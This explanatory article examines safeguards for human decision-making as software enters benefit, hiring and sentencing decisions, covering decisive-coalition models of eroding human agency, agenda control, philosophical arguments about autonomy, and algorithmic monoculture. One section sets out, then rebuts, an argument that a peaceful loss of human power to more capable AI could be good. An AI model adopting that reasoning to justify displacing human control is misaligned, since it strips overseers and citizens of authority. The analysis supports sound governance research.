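# Safeguards for human decision-making under automation: plural systems, accountable decision-makers, veto and exit rights, and private space

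## How decisions pass from people to automated systems

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or that a human makes largely by following the software's output. Employers use them to sort job applicants, banks to grant or refuse credit, and public agencies to award benefits or pick claims to investigate. Safeguards for human decision-making are the rules, rights and technical arrangements that preserve people's ability to decide these matters, or to challenge the outcome, once software takes part.

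The safeguard that helps depends on how the power to decide passed to the automated system. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 specialists (a survey in which experts can revise their answers over several rounds), lists "loss of human agency and autonomy" as a risk. The definition includes people handing key decisions to AI systems, as well as AI systems making decisions that reduce human control without anyone quite having handed it over. Both can happen in the same office through the ordinary workings of an automated decision.

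### From data to action

An office that pays a housing benefit might collect data on each claimant, such as declared income, rent, household size and earlier claims. A model, here a formula that engineers have fitted to past cases, turns those data into a score, such as the estimated probability *p* that the claim is valid. If *p* is above a threshold, the software triggers payment. If *p* is below it, the software refuses the claim or passes the file to an investigator. Simpler systems apply a fixed rule instead of a statistical model, such as an income ceiling, which is equivalent to a score of 0 or 1.

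The threshold reflects a judgement about which mistakes matter more, although it looks like a technical setting. Let *w* be the loss from paying an invalid claim and *h* the loss from refusing a valid one, including the harm to the claimant. If a claim has probability *p* of being valid, paying it has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*w* and refusing it has an expected loss of *ph*, so the office should pay when *p* is greater than *w*/(*w* + *h*). If both mistakes count equally, the threshold is 0.5. If the office considers a wrongful refusal four times as bad as a wrongful payment, the threshold falls to 0.2. Reversing those weights raises it to 0.8. With the same data, a claimant who scores 0.6 would be paid at a threshold of 0.5 but refused at 0.8.

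People still shape an automated decision by choosing the data, the threshold and what the model predicts. That last choice is easy to get wrong. A model trained on past officers' verdicts estimates what those officers would have done, and they may have been mistaken about which claims were valid. The designers make these choices once, in advance, for thousands of claimants they will never meet, whereas a caseworker weighs them again with each file. A comment in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* raises developers of general-purpose AI from "highly" to "primarily" responsible for lost autonomy because they fix the design, objectives and constraints within which everyone else acts. For a benefits score, the officials who set the threshold are surely primarily responsible too.

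Paying or refusing a claim also affects the data the office collects next. Auditors can check paid claims later, but they tend to have nothing to check for a refused claim unless the claimant appeals. The office therefore learns much more about the money it wasted than about the people it wrongly turned away.

### Software that decides, recommends or filters

Software can decide, recommend or filter. It decides when a score crosses a threshold and triggers an action without human intervention, as when a claim scores 0.3 and a refusal letter goes out. It recommends when an official sees the score and then chooses. It filters when it selects which files, candidates or options the official sees at all.

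Whether a score is a recommendation or a decision depends on what the official does with it. If officials accept every recommendation, the software is in effect deciding. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the American non-profit research organisation, suggests tracking how often humans override a recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and whether a system handles one task or many. He cares more about the trend in these figures than about any single reading, because each act of delegation may be sensible on its own. The override rate alone, though, doesn't show whether officials are checking recommendations properly. An official who overrules 2 in 100 may be approving the rest without review, or may be carefully checking recommendations that are right 98 times in 100.

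Komaitis (2026), in *How AI Reverses the Political Logic of the Internet*, goes further, arguing that decision-support tools in hiring, lending, policing and welfare already replace human deliberation in effect. His essay is political theory and offers no measurements, so it cannot establish how often officials defer to these tools. It is more useful on filtering, where his example is TikTok's "For You" feed. The user no longer picks from a list because the software delivers one video after another and adjusts to the user's reactions. Writing assistants have a milder effect, since the user still chooses the sentence, but increasingly from sentences the software has proposed. Komaitis argues that whoever controls such a system also controls how it frames questions and which trade-offs users don't see.

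Filtering is much older than software. A clerk who sorts the post has some power over what a decision-maker sees, and no panel could read ten thousand applications without help. Komaitis himself accepts that tools which people can inspect, modify and run on their own machines may increase a user's control. The people who decide therefore need to be able to find out what the filter left out and change its criterion.

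### Decisive coalitions and the RAND model

Social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into a joint decision, offers a way to state all this exactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives its basic question as "which procedures are there" for deriving a collective ranking of the alternatives from people's preferences. The alternatives can be policies, candidates or, here, granting and refusing a claim.

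A decisive coalition is a set of decision-makers who can settle an outcome if they agree, whatever the others want. It is minimal if it stops being decisive when any member leaves. Under ordinary voting rules, a decisive coalition stays decisive when members join, so a list of the minimal coalitions describes the whole distribution of power. A veto is the power to stop a decision, so anyone who holds one belongs to every coalition that can pass it.

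Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, apply this apparatus to groups that contain both people and AI systems. They propose three metrics for tracking collective agency, the capacity of humans to shape what their institutions do. The metrics are the distribution of decisive coalitions (which groups can settle outcomes), the size of the minimal coalitions, and how many members of those coalitions are human.

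Moon and Boudreaux's model has three pathways by which humans lose influence over decisions. In disenfranchisement, fewer humans hold decision-making roles. In AI enfranchisement, software gains decision-making power and so joins the decisive coalitions. In agenda control, software chooses which cases or options reach the people who decide. They also identify an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice.

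They wrote with governments, armies and critical infrastructure in mind, but a much smaller body is enough to show how the pathways differ.

### A benefits panel, before and after the score

Three officials, A, B and C, decide benefit claims by majority vote. Any two of them can grant or refuse a claim, so the decisive coalitions are {A, B}, {A, C}, {B, C} and {A, B, C}. The three pairs are minimal. No single official is decisive or has a veto. One simple measure of an official's power is how often their vote settles the case. A's vote does so when B and C disagree, which happens in two of the four ways B and C can vote, so A's power by this measure is one half.

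Now the office buys a scoring system, S. A score that clears the threshold counts as a vote to grant the claim. The office can install S in four ways.

| Arrangement | Minimal coalitions that can grant | Minimal coalitions that can refuse | How often one official's vote settles a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-human panel | any two of A, B, C | any two of A, B, C | 1/2 |
| S replaces C | {A, B}, {A, S}, {B, S} | {A, B}, {A, S}, {B, S} | 1/2 |
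| S must agree before a claim passes | S with any two of A, B, C | {S}, or any two of A, B, C | 1/4 |
| S chooses which claims the panel sees | any two of A, B, C, on the claims they see | any two of A, B, C, on the claims they see; {S} on the rest | 1/2 on the claims they see, 0 on the rest |
| S decides alone | {S} | {S} | 0 |

**The score replaces one member.** There are still three minimal coalitions of two members each, but only one is all human and the other two include software. In Moon and Boudreaux's terms, disenfranchisement and AI enfranchisement happen in the same step. As long as A and B think for themselves, the effect is modest, because S matters only when they disagree. But suppose B is short of time and always votes with the score, an example of what psychologists call automation bias. S and B then form a majority on every claim, so A's vote never counts and the software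 decides alone, even though the rules still give all three members equal votes. A list of coalitions based on the rules will miss this, so it is worth also collecting behavioural data such as override rates.

**No claim can be granted unless the software's score, S, clears the threshold.** The software can therefore refuse a claim even if all three officials support it. Counting the officials would not reveal their loss of power, because all three keep their seats. An official's vote decides the outcome only when the score has cleared the threshold and the other two officials disagree with each other, which is two of the eight possible combinations of the other three votes. The software's vote decides the outcome in four of the eight, whenever at least two officials are in favour.

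A veto helps whoever benefits when nothing passes. A new claimant receives no money by default, so the software's veto works against the claimant. If the panel were voting on whether to stop an existing payment, the same veto would let the payment continue.

The software's score determines which claims the panel sees. Suppose 1,000 claims come in and the software forwards 400. If the panel could read everything, it would grant 300 of those 400 and 200 of the other 600. Those 200 people lose a benefit that the panel would have given them, but the panel's records don't reveal the loss. They show all three members attending, arguing and deciding by majority as before, and rejecting a quarter of the claims they receive, which hardly looks like rubber-stamping.

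The same 300 people get paid under the filter as under the software veto, because in both arrangements a claim succeeds only if its score clears the threshold and at least two officials approve it. Counted over all claims, the coalitions are identical. But under the veto, the officials would vote on all 1,000 claims, approve 500 and see the software block 200 of those. The 200 recorded disagreements would give them grounds to complain about the threshold. Under the filter, they form no opinion on the missing claims, so there is no disagreement to record. For this reason Boudreaux, in the RAND interview, calls agenda control the subtlest of the three mechanisms and "practically invisible".

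The officials can estimate how many claims they are losing to the filter. If the office sent the panel a random 60 of the 600 withheld claims, the officials would approve about 20 on average, and could work out roughly how many of the 600 they would have approved. The coalition metrics reflect the filter only if the count includes every claim that arrives. A count of only the claims that reach a vote will show an all-human panel with its full powers.

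Agenda control over options can be stronger still. Suppose that the panel may award a full benefit, a partial one or none. A ranks them full, partial, none. B wants to save money without leaving anyone destitute and ranks them partial, none, full. C doubts the claim but thinks half-measures pointless, and ranks them none, full, partial. Then A and C together prefer full to partial, A and B prefer partial to none, and B and C prefer none to full. The majorities run in a circle. If the panel votes on two options at a time and the winner meets the remaining one, then as long as the officials vote as they honestly prefer:

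- partial against none, and the winner against full, ends in a full award;
- full against partial, and the winner against none, ends in no award;
- none against full, and the winner against partial, ends in a partial award.

Software that merely sets the order of business can produce any of the three results, and it casts no vote.

**The score alone determines the outcome.** Now {S} is the only minimal coalition, and the panel has reached, within its small domain, the end state that Moon and Boudreaux describe. The economist Kenneth Arrow earlier proved a related result about finite groups choosing among three or more options. If a procedure always yields a consistent ranking, respects unanimous preferences and compares two options only by how people rank those two, then one member must be a dictator, whose preference settles every choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's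 *Social Choice Theory*, most theorists now study what becomes possible when a procedure gives up one of these conditions. The theorem does not apply to a panel that only grants or refuses, because it has just two options.

Arrow's dictator was a person. An office in which one manager settles every claim also has a single minimal coalition, so the composition metric must distinguish concentration of power from loss of human power. A single coalition made up of software doesn't prove that the loss is permanent, since a minister could reinstate the panel next month. Whether anyone would still have the skill and authority to do so depends on institutions and can't be determined from a list of coalitions.

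### What a rule about human participation would have to cover

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum requirements for human presence in decisive coalitions when the stakes are high. They also want evaluations to track how AI systems change who decides, alongside existing tests of capability and safety, and Boudreaux says that RAND is developing "agency audits" to do this. The benefits panel suggests that a rule such as "every decisive coalition must include at least one human" could easily go wrong. The panel with one member replaced by software complies. The panel under a software veto complies for grants but not for refusals, because the software can refuse a claim alone. The panel that sees only the claims software lets through complies if an inspector checks just the claims it voted on, but not if the inspector checks every claim received. A workable rule would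 have to cover both grants and refusals and apply to each claim from the moment it arrives.

Lighter measures may not change any of this. One respondent in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* expected that labels showing the source of content, takedowns and choice screens would make harm less frequent but leave large gaps where users still delegate badly. The respondent put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% under business as usual and 5% with such measures. These figures are one person's guesses and deserve little weight, but the reasoning is sounder, because a choice screen can offer a claimant two portals without changing the coalitions behind either of them.

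The claimant belongs to no decisive coalition under any of the five arrangements, including the all-human panel. Restoring the officials' votes would protect their power to decide, but would help the claimant only to the extent that the officials judge well.

### Five safeguards

Proposals for protecting both groups come from separate literatures in ethics, law, economics and computer science, though some writers combine several proposals. Komaitis, for example, asks for a plurality of systems, standing to contest automated decisions and a real possibility of exit. Five kinds of safeguard recur, and each addresses a different part of the problem.

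Avoiding dependence on a single system means that different offices use different scores, so the same software is not part of every panel a person faces. Naming a person who answers for each decision leaves the coalitions as they are but makes someone responsible for explaining and justifying the result, including the threshold. A power to overrule or block changes the coalitions, either by giving an official the final say over the score or by letting the claimant require a human to reconsider. A right to leave lets the claimant withdraw the case from the software and still receive the benefit. Private space applies earlier, at the data stage. It keeps some times, places and kinds of information free from measurement, prediction and steering, so they produce no data to score.

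## Reasons to protect human decision-making, and the case against

All five safeguards take time or money, and some of them can make decisions worse. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave up a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes. The community had pressed for human judgement, which found defective pipes at a far lower rate. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) lists Flint among the signs of public unease about machine decisions. The case is awkward for anyone who shares that unease, because the city made a mistake if its goal in choosing where to dig was to find defective pipes.

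Human decision-making has instrumental value if it leads to something else worth having, such as fewer wrongful refusals. It has non-instrumental value if there would be a reason to want it even when a machine's results were equally good. Suppose the average harm from mistakes is *a* per case when people decide and *b* when software decides, with wrongful grants and wrongful refusals weighted as the office chooses. If only accuracy matters, people should decide only when *a* is less than *b*. If human decision-making also has value *v* in itself, people should decide as long as *a* − *b* is less than *v*. For decisions about water pipes, *v* seems to be zero, but many people would set it much higher for prison sentences.

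Moral theories differ on whether *v* exists. Autonomy is central to Kant's ethics and fundamental to John Stuart Mill's liberalism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, but the ethics of care, virtue ethics and some kinds of utilitarianism do not start from autonomy.

### Being part-author of one's life

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), describes an autonomous person as partly the author of their own life. Such a person needs the mental abilities to form plans and carry them out, an adequate range of options, and independence, meaning freedom from coercion and manipulation. Two of his examples show that someone can make many choices and still lack an adequate range of options. A man stuck in a pit with plenty of food can decide when to eat and sleep, but nothing he decides makes much difference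 to his life. A woman hunted by a fierce animal on an island makes choices that matter enormously, but all of them are about staying alive.

Raz was not writing about software, but his account supports an argument about it:

1. A life goes well partly because the person living it shapes it through their own choices.
2. People can do this only if they have the mental abilities, the options and the independence.
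3. Automated decisions can take away options or independence even when each decision is correct by its own standard.
4. So there is a reason to limit or rearrange automated decisions, however accurate they are.

The case for protecting human decision-making depends mostly on the claim that even correct decisions can take something away from people, which is only sometimes true. A claimant whose rent support arrives in a day instead of six months has more options, whether a person or a machine approved it. Since claimants had no vote even when the panel was all human, Raz's conditions protect their choices about their own lives much more directly than they protect an official's place on the panel.

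Variety among systems helps preserve people's options, because an applicant rejected by one employer's software may still be accepted by another's. A right to leave adds another option and protects independence, since people can walk away from a system that pressures them. Private space also protects independence by limiting the data available for steering people. Getting reasons from a named decision-maker and being able to contest them helps people use their mental abilities, because nobody can plan around a refusal they don't understand. A reviewer's power to overrule the software helps the claimant only when it restores an option that the software wrongly closed.

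It is harder to say how many options are enough. Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, prefers to ask which set of options is best for people, and sees no plausible case for providing everyone with even an adequate range. He also thinks that some people need access to morally bad options, which Raz denies. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* also finds Raz's dismissal of bad options too strong. If an app filtered out only degrading or cruel pursuits, its users would lose nothing that Raz values in a range of options, but on Wall's view some of them might be left with too few.

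Cavalli, in *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI*, doubts that people's choices are their own to begin with. He cites an experiment at Lund University in which participants picked the more attractive face and were then given one they had not picked. Most didn't notice, and explained their "choice" anyway. Cavalli concludes that autonomy is a matter of degree and depends on a person's surroundings. Raz can accept that, since options and independence are features of those surroundings. But the experiment does make independence harder to check, because people's assurance that they chose freely is weak evidence. The same caution seems sensible when an official signs a refusal that an automated system recommended and gives fluent reasons for it.

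### Power that nobody can check

*Freedom in an Age of Algocracy* (Danaher 2020) observes that critics of government by algorithm have struggled to explain exactly how it makes anyone less free. The philosopher Philip Pettit offers one explanation in *Republicanism* (1997), although he developed it for politics in general. He defines freedom as non-domination, which means that people are unfree when someone else has the power to interfere in their choices at will, even if that person never uses it. A slave whose kind master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time.

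The argument's first premise is that power over someone's important choices is objectionable if that person has no way to check it, even if the holder uses it well. The second is that an automated system can give its operator this kind of power over applicants. Good results therefore do not settle whether the system is acceptable. The benefits office could raise its threshold overnight, and some claimants would lose the money without anyone having looked at their files. The office has this power even though it has so far left the threshold alone.

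In Pettit's view, domination is a relation between agents, so the complaint is against the office or company that controls the score, not the formula. The complaint applies equally to a caseworker whom nobody supervises. An office that uses a program with a published rule it can't change without notice might dominate claimants less than that caseworker does. Pettit's view therefore supports checks on whoever holds the power, but not a general preference for human decisions over automated ones.

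Huq is sympathetic to the worry about power, since the organisations best able to use machine learning already have more power than the public. But he doubts that an individual right would help, because fifty years of procedural rights in American criminal justice suggest to him that the state finds other ways to exert influence. He would rather break up concentrations of power directly. This is a good objection to relying on appeals alone, but it is less persuasive against having appeals at all, because a tenant who can force an office to reconsider a refusal has gained something, even if the office remains far more powerful.

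### Decisions that citizens cannot follow or join

Citizens have a different complaint when the state uses software to make binding decisions. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms structure and constrain how people deal with each other and with the data behind decisions. His argument is short:

1. Legitimate public decision-making must allow people to take part in it and to understand it.
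2. Growing reliance on algocratic systems limits both.
3. So that reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Legitimacy here is what gives a public body the right to exercise coercive authority over people. Danaher thinks it depends on both outcomes and procedure. A court that tortured witnesses to get accurate evidence would fail on procedure, and one that treated everyone with respect but reached terrible verdicts would fail on outcomes. He also separates opacity from the more familiar worry about secret data collection. A government could get every citizen's consent to use their data and still make decisions in ways none of them could understand.

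Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse, where software places each item wherever there is shelf space, so a book may sit beside a kettle. Workers know that the arrangement saves room, but they can't find anything without the software. He argues that such a general understanding is not enough when the state uses software to select people for tax audits. Citizens must be able to examine and criticise the factors the system uses, even if they don't understand every line of code. This is difficult because of trade secrets and official secrecy, because even programmers can't fully interpret some machine-learning models, and because each new program usually runs on top of several older ones.

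A requirement that people understand public decisions may rule out many decisions that humans already make. Huq points out that criminal courts already baffle most defendants and that many official decisions come without reasons. Danaher can reply that existing failures don't justify adding more, but the comparison shows that automation need not make decisions harder to understand. A fixed income ceiling is far easier to follow than an experienced caseworker's hunch, so Danaher's second premise is strongest for complex models.

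Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that opaque government is illegitimate because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of the duties owed to them. He says algorithmic decision-makers don't seem to be subject to those duties in the relevant way, so critics need a ground other than opacity for calling them illegitimate. The obvious reply is that the duties still bind the agency that uses the algorithm. Volkov's argument is still useful in practice because it directs attention to the specific right that opacity damages. For example, a refusal letter without reasons makes a right of appeal nearly useless.

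Danaher does not recommend dismantling these systems. Understaffed tax agencies can use them to find evasion that their officials would miss, and he thinks careful designers may be able to reduce bias. Chomanski (2022), in *Legitimacy and automated decisions*, also finds good reasons for governments to use algorithmic decision support, but warns that the threat to legitimacy has troubling implications for social justice.

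### Values without a common scale

Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, rejects the view that the right decision is always the one that best satisfies people's preferences. If that view were correct, deciding would be a matter of prediction and optimisation, and software might well do it better than people. But the view would also justify feeding a few Christians to the lions if the crowd of bloodthirsty Romans were large enough. Preferences can also reflect prejudice, false information or adaptation to oppressive circumstances. A claimant who has learned to expect refusals may no longer want to apply, and a system that maximised satisfied preferences would not measure this as a loss.

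Tasioulas also has an argument that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences being defective. Values such as justice, mercy, achievement and friendship have no common scale, so some choices have several acceptable answers and no best one for an optimising function to find. Teaching, for example, may suit someone better than surgery without being better than every other career open to them. People also develop their tastes and characters by choosing for themselves. These are reasons to leave such choices to people, even if a machine could predict the consequences perfectly. Because values have no common scale, *v* can't be an exact quantity and is only a reminder that something besides error is at stake.

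The argument from self-expression is convincing for a student choosing a career but weaker for a judge, whose self-expression is a poor reason for someone else to spend another year in prison. Tasioulas accepts that a judge's freedom must be weighed against treating like cases alike, and he has a separate argument for human judges that applies even when there is a single right answer. He argues that patients care about the accuracy of a cancer diagnosis and hardly at all about whether a doctor or a program made it, but that a criminal sentence is different. A robot judge can't share in human solidarity or answer for the decision as a human judge can, so in his view using one sacrifices a reciprocity between fellow citizens that is central to the rule of law. This argument depends heavily on intuition, and a defendant who expects a hostile judge might gladly give up that reciprocity for a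 shorter sentence.

### The case for better machine decisions

Huq, who opposes a right to a human decision, first argues that every automated decision already has a human element because people design the software. The right would therefore add something only if it guaranteed human judgement after the software has classified someone.

The most persuasive example for a right to human review is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whose story Huq takes from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Taylor lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and one conscientious official found the mistake. Huq thinks her case is misleading because it draws attention to one error rather than the total number of errors. Suppose software gets 100 out of 1,000 claims wrong. An official reviews them all, corrects half of the mistakes, and wrongly reverses 6% of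 the 900 correct decisions. The official has fixed 50 mistakes but added 54, so the total rises to 104. If the official wrongly reversed only 5%, that would add 45 mistakes and the total would fall to 95. Huq calls human review that increases error "undue process".

Several studies of probation officers and other professionals found that their overrides made predictions of reoffending less accurate. Berk, Sorenson and Barnes, whom Huq cites, estimated that machine-led decisions could cut repeat offending among domestic-violence defendants who win release from 20% to 10%. In 2005 the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines, in effect a simple algorithm on paper, advisory instead of binding. Differences between judges' sentences then rose sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies also found wider racial disparities.

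Huq thinks human review is still flawed when limited to people who lose, because those with money, education and confidence are more likely to appeal, whether or not they deserve to win. He imagines an undeserving "Elizabeth Taylor" who appeals alongside Catherine, and an official who can't reliably tell them apart. In many schemes the law also fixes in advance which facts count, so a claimant's other reasons are irrelevant even if the official is sympathetic. If the software is missing an important fact, the office should add it for everyone instead of correcting one file at a time.

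Dignity does not clearly favour human decision-makers either. A claimant has to reveal their failings to an overworked official, a stranger with power over them who may dislike them. Cary Coglianese, in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, adds the example of eBay's automated dispute tool, whose users are more likely to return to the site than customers who never had a dispute. He expects that people may one day demand a right to have machines make decisions.

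Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein make a related case in *Noise* (2021), where "noise" means unwanted variation between judgements. Statisticians split average squared error into bias squared plus variance. Suppose that the right sentence for some offence is five years, and that judges give six on average, with a standard deviation of two. Their average squared error is 1² + 2², or 5. A program that gave everyone six years would be just as biased, but its average squared error would be 1.

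Tasioulas replies that the arithmetic assumes a single right sentence. If anything from four to six years is defensible, some of the variation is not error. He similarly objects to treating bail as a prediction of whether the accused will flee or reoffend, since a judge may also consider the gravity of the charge and what detention would do to the accused's children. Huq accepts that machines are unsuitable for decisions with an ethical component, so his disagreement with Tasioulas is less about principle than about whether decisions such as bail are purely predictive.

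Solove and Matsumi (2023) offer another reply in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*. They argue that human flaws don't show that a machine would do better, because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. Huq's advice to fix the system for everyone also depends on someone finding out what is wrong with it. Cases like Taylor's are one of the main ways an office could learn that its records are faulty, because it otherwise hears little about wrongful refusals. Huq allows that individual review may help find such faults. He also concedes that differences between judges in the sentencing figures don't by themselves prove that anyone got the wrong sentence.

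Huq instead proposes a legally enforceable right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", one that avoids flawed training data and meets common industry standards. Somebody would have to answer for the software and disclose enough about it for people to sue, which is most of what accountability requires. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, agrees with Huq that the European version of the right has "failed on all counts", from accuracy to dignity, but wants the law to support human agency before, after and above the individual decision. Someone can therefore reject a general right to a human decision and still support the other safeguards.

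### Would a peaceful loss of human power matter?

A more radical argument denies that human power deserves protection as such. It concerns humanity's share of power in a world of far more capable AI, and it starts from preference utilitarianism, which counts everyone's preferences equally:

1. A group can lose relative power without its members becoming worse off. Industrialisation ended the dominance of aristocrats, but many of them lived no worse than before.
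2. Others may gain. Most people were not aristocrats, and future AI systems may have interests that count morally.
3. From an impartial standpoint, it matters whether a mind is sentient, and not whether it is biological.
4. So a peaceful and lawful loss of relative human power could be good overall.

One objection is that humans would have nothing to trade once machines outcompeted them at almost everything. Defenders answer that people would still own land, businesses and investments, and could live off them as retirees do. They point out that the law already protects each individual from the combined strength of everyone else. Critics respond that the law could not protect people from far more capable machines, just as a law passed by chimpanzees could never have kept humans out of their forests, and that machines would eventually own nearly all capital if they managed it better than people.

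The critics seem to have the better of this exchange. The law protects a weak individual today partly because the police, judges and voters who uphold it need the same protection. It is unclear whether the law would still do so if they lost their power. Pettit would add that people whose comfort depends on someone else's will are not free. In any case, the argument doesn't support handing over benefit decisions now. Nobody thinks a formula for scoring housing claims has interests of its own, so the power officials lose goes to whoever controls the formula.

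### What changes if human decision has value in itself

If human decision-making is valuable only for its accuracy, each safeguard is justified only as long as it reduces error. An office should employ a human reviewer only while the reviewer removes more error than they add, and should end the role if a trial shows otherwise. Refusing someone without giving reasons would not wrong them if the refusal was correct, although reasons might still help to uncover incorrect refusals. Using different systems would be justified if they made mistakes about different people. Private space would be hard to defend, because more data often improves prediction.

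If human decision-making also has value in itself, some protection would be justified even if machines made no mistakes. But when people make more mistakes than the machine, someone is harmed by the extra ones, so it matters who benefits from keeping a person in charge. An official's satisfaction in exercising judgement can't justify ten extra wrongful refusals, though a claimant's wish for a hearing before a person can justify some extra risk of a mistake in that claimant's own case. The justification is weaker when the mistake would harm someone else, such as the next victim of a defendant whom a lenient judge releases.

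Non-domination and legitimacy are harder to count as reasons for or against protecting human decision-making. Both require reasons for decisions and checks on them, which a human official may fail to provide and a well-designed automated process can partly provide.

### Four tests for the safeguards

These arguments yield four tests: error, answerability, range of options and independence.

The error test compares whole arrangements of software and people by the wrongful grants and refusals they produce among all applicants, including those a filter removed. It also compares how the mistakes fall across groups. Huq warns that the common measures of false positives can't all be equal across groups, so someone has to choose which inequality matters most.

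A decision passes the answerability test if the person affected can get the reasons that actually settled it from someone with the authority to reconsider it, so a human signature alone is not enough. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to cut the time for an unemployment-benefit ruling from three hours to five minutes. A program drafts a recommendation from the hearing transcript and the evidence, and a human referee reviews it. A referee who agrees only has to sign, but one who disagrees has to revise the document, and the agency then investigates the discrepancy. Every claimant would formally get a human decision, but perhaps no human would have worked out the reasons in it.

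A person's range of options is what they can still do after a refusal. If ten employers all use the same screening software, an applicant it rejects may have only one real chance among them.

Independence combines Raz's concern about manipulation with Pettit's concern about unchecked power. People lack it if an operator can steer them without their noticing or change the rules for them at will. Reviewers need it too, since an official who risks getting into trouble each time they override the system is hardly free to judge.

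An arrangement can pass one test and fail another. Appeals to a human may improve answerability but add errors. A single, highly accurate national scoring system would make few errors but limit people's options, because anyone it misjudged would have nowhere else to apply.

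## Avoiding dependence on a single system

Researchers call it monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms, and polyculture when they rely on different ones. The terms come from farming, where one disease can ruin every field planted with the same crop.

Most of the research is about hiring, because people apply to many employers and a few vendors supply much of the screening software. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2023, over 60% of the Fortune 100 used algorithms from one vendor, HireVue.

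### Why sharing an algorithm might do harm

Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), worry about systemic rejection, in which one person is turned down everywhere they apply. Any screening system makes some arbitrary mistakes, and one arbitrary rejection matters little if the next employer judges differently. But if every employer uses the same system, they all reject the applicant because of the same mistake.

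Suppose four employers each reject 40% of applicants. If their judgements are independent, the chance that all four reject a given applicant is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 2.6%. If they share one model that always gives the same answer for the same applicant, the chance is 40%. An inspector who visited only one employer would find a 40% rejection rate in both cases.

Most real cases lie in between. Suppose half of the applicants are strong and each employer rejects 20% of them, while the other half are weak and each employer rejects 60%. Every employer still rejects 40% overall, and none copies another, but now 6.6% of applicants are rejected everywhere. Employers who share only a sensible idea of who is qualified will reject the same people more often than they would by chance.

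*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures how much rejections coincide by dividing the observed rate of systemic rejection, in which every decision-maker rejects the same person, by the rate expected if their decisions were independent. A ratio of 1 means the rejections coincide no more often than they would by chance. The ratio is 2.6 for the strong and weak applicants and 15.6 for the single shared model. A high ratio can arise because the decision-makers share an error or because they all correctly reject the same weak applicants.

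Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), argue that monoculture can also hurt the employers. In their model, two firms, in random order, each hire one candidate. Each firm ranks the candidates using either a shared algorithm or its own recruiter, who is less accurate but judges independently. For example, there might be one outstanding candidate and two ordinary ones. The algorithm ranks the outstanding candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%. For each recruiter, the figures are 50%, 30% and 20%.

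| How the firms rank candidates | Chance that each firm hires the outstanding candidate | Chance that either firm does |
|---|---|---|
| Both use recruiters | 41.25% | 82.5% |
| One uses the algorithm, one a recruiter | 47.5% with the algorithm, 38% with the recruiter | 85.5% |
| Both use the algorithm | 40% | 80% |

Each firm is more likely to hire the outstanding candidate if it uses the algorithm, whether the other firm uses a recruiter (47.5% against 41.25%) or the algorithm (40% against 38%). So both adopt it, and the candidate ends up without a job more often than if both had kept their recruiters. When the shared algorithm ranks the candidate last, neither firm hires them, whereas a second recruiter sometimes catches a candidate the first one missed.

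The loss in this example is only 2.5 percentage points. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) extend the model to any number of firms and sources of advice (this Kleinberg is Robert, not Jon). They prove that when each firm picks its source in its own interest, the total value of the people hired is at least half of the best achievable total. The proof assumes that every source is more likely to rank two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. The guarantee weakens as sources depart from that assumption, and without any such condition the loss has no limit. The result is therefore least reassuring for a shared algorithm with a systematic bias against some group. It also counts only the value of the people hired and does not measure how rejected applicants fare.

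### What one vendor's records show

Detecting systemic rejection requires records that track the same person across employers. Bommasani and colleagues obtained such records from pymetrics, a vendor of hiring software. The records cover December 2018 to December 2022 and contain about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Under the agreement, pymetrics could ask the researchers to remove confidential company information, but it could not veto the findings.

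Pymetrics has applicants play 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, it trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommends those above 0.5. An applicant's game results stay on file for 330 days, so several employers' models may score the same set of results.

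On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications. The study counts this as rejection, since a typical position drew about 2,400 applications and recruiters could hardly read them all. In 42 cases, employers used the same model as another employer, but very few people applied to two employers that shared a model, so the main findings are about different models from one vendor.

The researchers calculated an independence baseline to judge whether rejections coincided more often than they would if they were independent. If someone applied to *k* positions with rejection rates *r*₁ to *r*ₖ, the baseline chance of being rejected from all of them is *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₖ. The researchers averaged this chance over all applicants who made *k* applications. The average is the rate of total rejection they would expect if a different, randomly chosen person had applied to each position.

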